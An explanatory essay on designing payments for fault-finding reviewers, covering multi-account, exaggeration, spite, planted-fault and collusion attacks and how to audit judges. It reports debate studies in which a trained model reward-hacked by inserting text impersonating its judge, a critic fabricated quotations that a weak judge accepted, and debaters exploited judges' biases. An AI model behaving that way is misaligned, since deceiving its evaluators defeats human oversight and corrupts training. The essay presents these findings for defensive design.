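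A market scoring rule, which pays for each change to a public forecast, removes the gain from both versions of the attack. The saboteur loses 0.75 by moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0, and the rescuer earns 1 by moving it from 0 to 1. Together they earn 0.25, the same as one account would earn by moving the forecast straight to 1. A participant who knows nothing loses 0.25 on average by making these moves. The drawback is that the rule requires deposits, without which the attack would earn four times as much as honest forecasting.

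### Exaggerating to finish first

One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer, but a proper scoring rule stops encouraging honesty when only the best score wins. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

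Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose they are reviewers estimating the chance of a fault. If both report honestly, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if there is no fault, which she thinks is 20 per cent likely. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever there is a fault, which she thinks is 80 per cent likely. Misreporting raises her expected Brier loss by only 0.0225. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) notes more generally that forecasters may accept a worse average score in return for a more variable one.

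Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

One sign of such behaviour is a cluster of reports near 0 and 1 that turn out wrong more often than those probabilities imply. The company can compare these reports with the probabilities the same people give on questions without a ranking.

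Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. Each of n reviewers starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the company adjusts it by

(own score − average score of the others) / n,

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. The reviewer who believes 0.8 now thinks she has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4 per cent if she reports 0.95.

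The drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. If her rival is right that a fault is 90 per cent likely, he wins only 50.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also propose running one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. After 100 programs, a reviewer whose average Brier loss is 0.05 lower than her only rival's would win the prize about 69 per cent of the time. After 1,000, she would win it about 94 per cent of the time. This version assumes that evidence about one program doesn't change anyone's beliefs about another.

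*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) also recommends lotteries, but warns that the old problem returns if they favour the top scores too heavily. It adds that forecasters may value a high rank more than the prize, and can advertise the contests they won without mentioning the others. A company that uses a lottery should therefore not also publish a league table.

### When competition helps the average

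Exaggeration can improve the group's answer. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* compares the average forecast of people competing for a prize with the average of their honest forecasts. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) explain in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* that these competitors emphasise what only they know, which makes their forecasts less correlated and the average more accurate.

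For example, five reviewers estimate how long a repair will take. They all see the same public figure, which has a typical error of 6 hours, and each has a private estimate with an independent error of the same size. Honest reviewers weight the two numbers equally. Their average misses by about 3.3 hours, because all five estimates include the public figure's error. If competition leads them to give their private estimates 80 per cent of the weight, each reviewer's typical error rises from 4.2 to 4.9 hours, but the error of the average falls to 2.5 hours.

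This depends on how far the evaluators exaggerate. If they exaggerated until the weights were 150 per cent on the private estimate and −50 per cent on the public figure, the average would miss by 5 hours. A company that knows the public figure and its reliability could also ask for honest reports and remove the excess weight itself, which would reduce the error to about 2.4 hours. Witkowski and colleagues similarly reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. Competition is most useful to a principal who can't tell what the evaluators have in common and can only average their reports.

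### Harming rivals

In a ranking, a reviewer gains when a rival does badly. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which programs can occasionally make an opponent lose 100 points, undetected and without losing anything themselves. Programs paid money for their own points would gain nothing by doing this. Under a ranking, they would always benefit from it, even if they had to give up a few points of their own.

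Reviewers get such an opportunity when the company asks them to check one another's objections. Suppose the top reviewer wins a $1,000 prize, and one reviewer thinks that getting a rival's valid objection rejected would raise her own chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Getting it rejected is then worth $20 to her. If she believes the objection has a 0.8 chance of being right but reports 0.4, she expects to lose only $1.60 under a Brier score paid at $10 a point.

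The incentive to judge rivals harshly is usually weaker in a large contest, because a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two people have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, each gains whatever the other loses. The company can look for this bias by assigning objections to checkers at random and comparing how harshly they judge close rivals with how harshly they judge everyone else.

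Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the participants into two groups. Members of group A face only members of group B, and the organiser ranks each group separately. Reviewers would then never check a competitor's objection. Academic conferences can use the same idea when authors also serve as referees, by not giving them papers that compete with their own.

One drawback is that scores would be less precise. With 40 participants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39, which would make the random error in a score about 40 per cent larger. Outsiders might also merge the two rankings and bring back the incentive. Publishing only ranks would make that harder, but a close second would then look no better than a distant one, which would give people more reason to gamble on finishing first.

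Lotteries don't solve this problem, because a reviewer's odds improve when the others score badly. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes subtracting the other forecasters' average payment from each forecaster's own, but this doesn't solve it either. These rules encourage honest forecasts only if nobody can affect a rival's forecast.

### Planted faults and accomplices

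A programmer can leave a fault in a program for a friend to find. If each upheld objection pays $100, the pair makes $100 each time. Checking the objection won't expose them, because the fault is real.

If the company charges the programmer $100 for every confirmed fault, the pair gains nothing. But programmers who make honest mistakes would also pay, so they might hide faults they find in their own work or turn down difficult jobs. Refusing rewards for faults in a teammate's code does less harm, but it covers only the relationships the company knows about.

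The faults that the company inserts to measure its reviewers can help detect planting. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 per cent of those faults but has found nine of the ten faults in one programmer's work. If all the faults were equally hard to find, the chance that she did this well by luck would be about one in 7,000. But 50 reviewers and 50 programmers form 2,500 pairs, so if each pair had a similar number of faults, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one such record arising by luck. Such a record is a good reason to examine the history of the code, but not enough for an accusation.

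Reviewers can also stage a disagreement. One makes a false claim, and an accomplice corrects it and collects the reward. As with the two accounts, the pair profits if the first loses less than the second gains. The company can prevent this by deducting the reward for a correction from whoever made the false claim, but honest reviewers will then be more hesitant to take a position.

Friends who exchange findings make one discovery look like several. Splitting the reward among duplicates limits what they earn, but each still gets a better record. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared discoveries, since independent reviewers often find the same real fault but rarely report the same false one. This test works less well for language models, which often make the same mistakes without contact. Sealing first reports stops friends from copying each other's submissions, but not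 from talking beforehand. Assigning them different programs would stop them from sharing findings, but it would also prevent useful cooperation between people who each have part of the evidence for a fault. The company could let such people register as a team and pay them as one reviewer.

### Who judges whether an objection was useful

All these remedies rely on somebody deciding whether an objection was right. With a $100 reward and a $25 deposit, inventing objections becomes profitable once the judge upholds more than one in five of them. A judge who has to weigh arguments may reward the most persuasive reviewer instead of the most useful one. Persuasion is much less likely to affect the result of a test that reproduces a software fault, so the company should use such a test wherever it can.

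Hearing the other side seems to help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology. They led about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single expert argued for an assigned answer, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Even after a debate, the judges chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40 per cent of the time.

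A skilled debater can also exploit a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 human judges sided with a debater who did this, and only 59 correctly identified that debater afterwards. Judges who mentioned a bias were swayed about as often as the rest. Of the eight who based their decision on inconsistencies in a debater's story, only two sided with the debater who exploited biases. Eight people are too few to prove much, but asking judges to check for contradictions takes little effort.

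In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0, although the fall could be due to chance. Adding judges does not reliably help. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models scored 89.61 per cent and the best single model 89.55, because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes. The panel also needed three times as much computation. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges discussed a case, correct minorities changed their minds more often than incorrect ones. In diverse panels, incorrect minorities did so more often.

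Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

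In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the work much less often when a critic was present, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. With only five pairings, this is a hypothesis, but it suggests two things a company can test in advance: whether the critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

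### Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

These experiments used existing models without training them further. Training is a harder test, because a model can learn to do whatever persuades the judge. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns to earn more reward without doing the task better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In the first, a weaker model, which didn't change during training, voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour became the reward r. In the second, the model being trained also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted and received 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

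Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert text impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
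|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the right answers. The difference in peaks is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse, since a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

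The critic also tried to game the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though such limits may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Although instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely did so by the end of training, because it was rewarded only for attacking. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the stronger judge's level. Replies may therefore matter more after a critic has learned through training to mislead the judge than they did in Elasky and colleagues' debates, which involved no training.

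In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. A company that pays for objections can't accept this, because it acts on them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate works only if both sides are trying to win, and that models with a shared interest in deceiving the judge could collude. Kenton and colleagues told both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge, and the solver still learned from the reward to answer correctly. But the reward set the two against each other, so this result doesn't show what would happen if both gained from deception.

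### Incentives that the agents didn't learn

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the opposite result for a different game. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats until a stronger model can check what remains. The estimator's penalty is its Brier loss, and the prover earns rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers. In theory, this makes it hard for a dishonest prover to hide a flaw deep in a complicated argument.

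According to the abstract, the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, but the detailed results show only that they hardly learned at all. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate its probabilities remained near 0.5. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its reward was mostly negative. Some of the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim.

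| | Kenton and colleagues | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics problems | Questions about long passages |
| Trained models | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Structure | A solution and a short critique | Repeated division into smaller claims |
| Source of the reward | Weaker model, average of eight votes | Stronger models that check the final claim |
| Outcome | Higher accuracy that lasted | Little or no learning |

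The two studies are compatible. Kenton and colleagues had more capable models, a simpler game and a steadier reward, so their agents could learn what the reward encouraged, including how to bluff. Guan and Hou's agents had to produce sensible smaller claims before the reward meant much, and they often failed to. Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only problem, but they list small models and limited computing power among their limitations, and the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 rounds. Their experiment shows that training can fail to find a strategy even when it is proven to be the best one, but it can't show whether the game's incentives would work on agents able to follow them.

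### Trying to break the scheme before relying on it

The company should begin with simulation. A program given the pay formula can try every combination of reports, from one account and from several, and compare the earnings with those of honest participants. It should test both attackers who know the answer and attackers who don't, because under charged losses the two-account attack looks harmless if only the first kind is tested. If the rules are too complicated to try every combination, the company can give language models the formula and ask them to earn as much as possible.

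If the company plans to train AI evaluators, Guan and Hou advise first confirming that the final check is reliable, then training the estimator alone, then training the prover against a fixed estimator, and only then training both together.

The company also needs to test the judge, which it can do by mixing invented objections with real ones and counting how many of the invented ones the judge upholds. At the earlier prices, an evaluator who invents objections loses an average of $10 per attempt if the judge upholds 12 per cent of them, but gains about $6 if the judge upholds 25 per cent.

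Once real objections arrive, an independent engineer should audit random samples of the objections the judge accepted and rejected, without knowing which are which. Suppose the judge accepts 100 objections and rejects 200. The engineer checks 20 accepted ones and finds two mistaken, then checks 40 rejected ones and finds four valid. This suggests that the judge accepted about 90 valid objections and rejected about 20, or 18 per cent of the valid ones. Auditing only the accepted objections would not have revealed these wrongful rejections. With samples this small, the number of valid objections rejected could plausibly be from 6 to 47. At $200 a check, the audit costs $12,000.

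Rewards should start small to limit the damage from unforeseen attacks. Large rewards can also make honest work worse. Zellner and colleagues cite a review by Camerer and Hogarth, which found that incentives helped when more effort improved the result but could hurt on complicated problems. But a small trial can't show how people will behave when more money is at stake. The ignorant participant with two accounts and one honest colleague makes 12.5 cents per program at $1 a point, which is hardly worth the trouble, but $12.50 at $100 a point. The company should therefore raise the rewards in steps and repeat the audits and the inserted-fault tests after each one. It should also decide beforehand which results would make it stop, because by the time the results come in, some reviewers will have an interest in keeping the scheme as it is.
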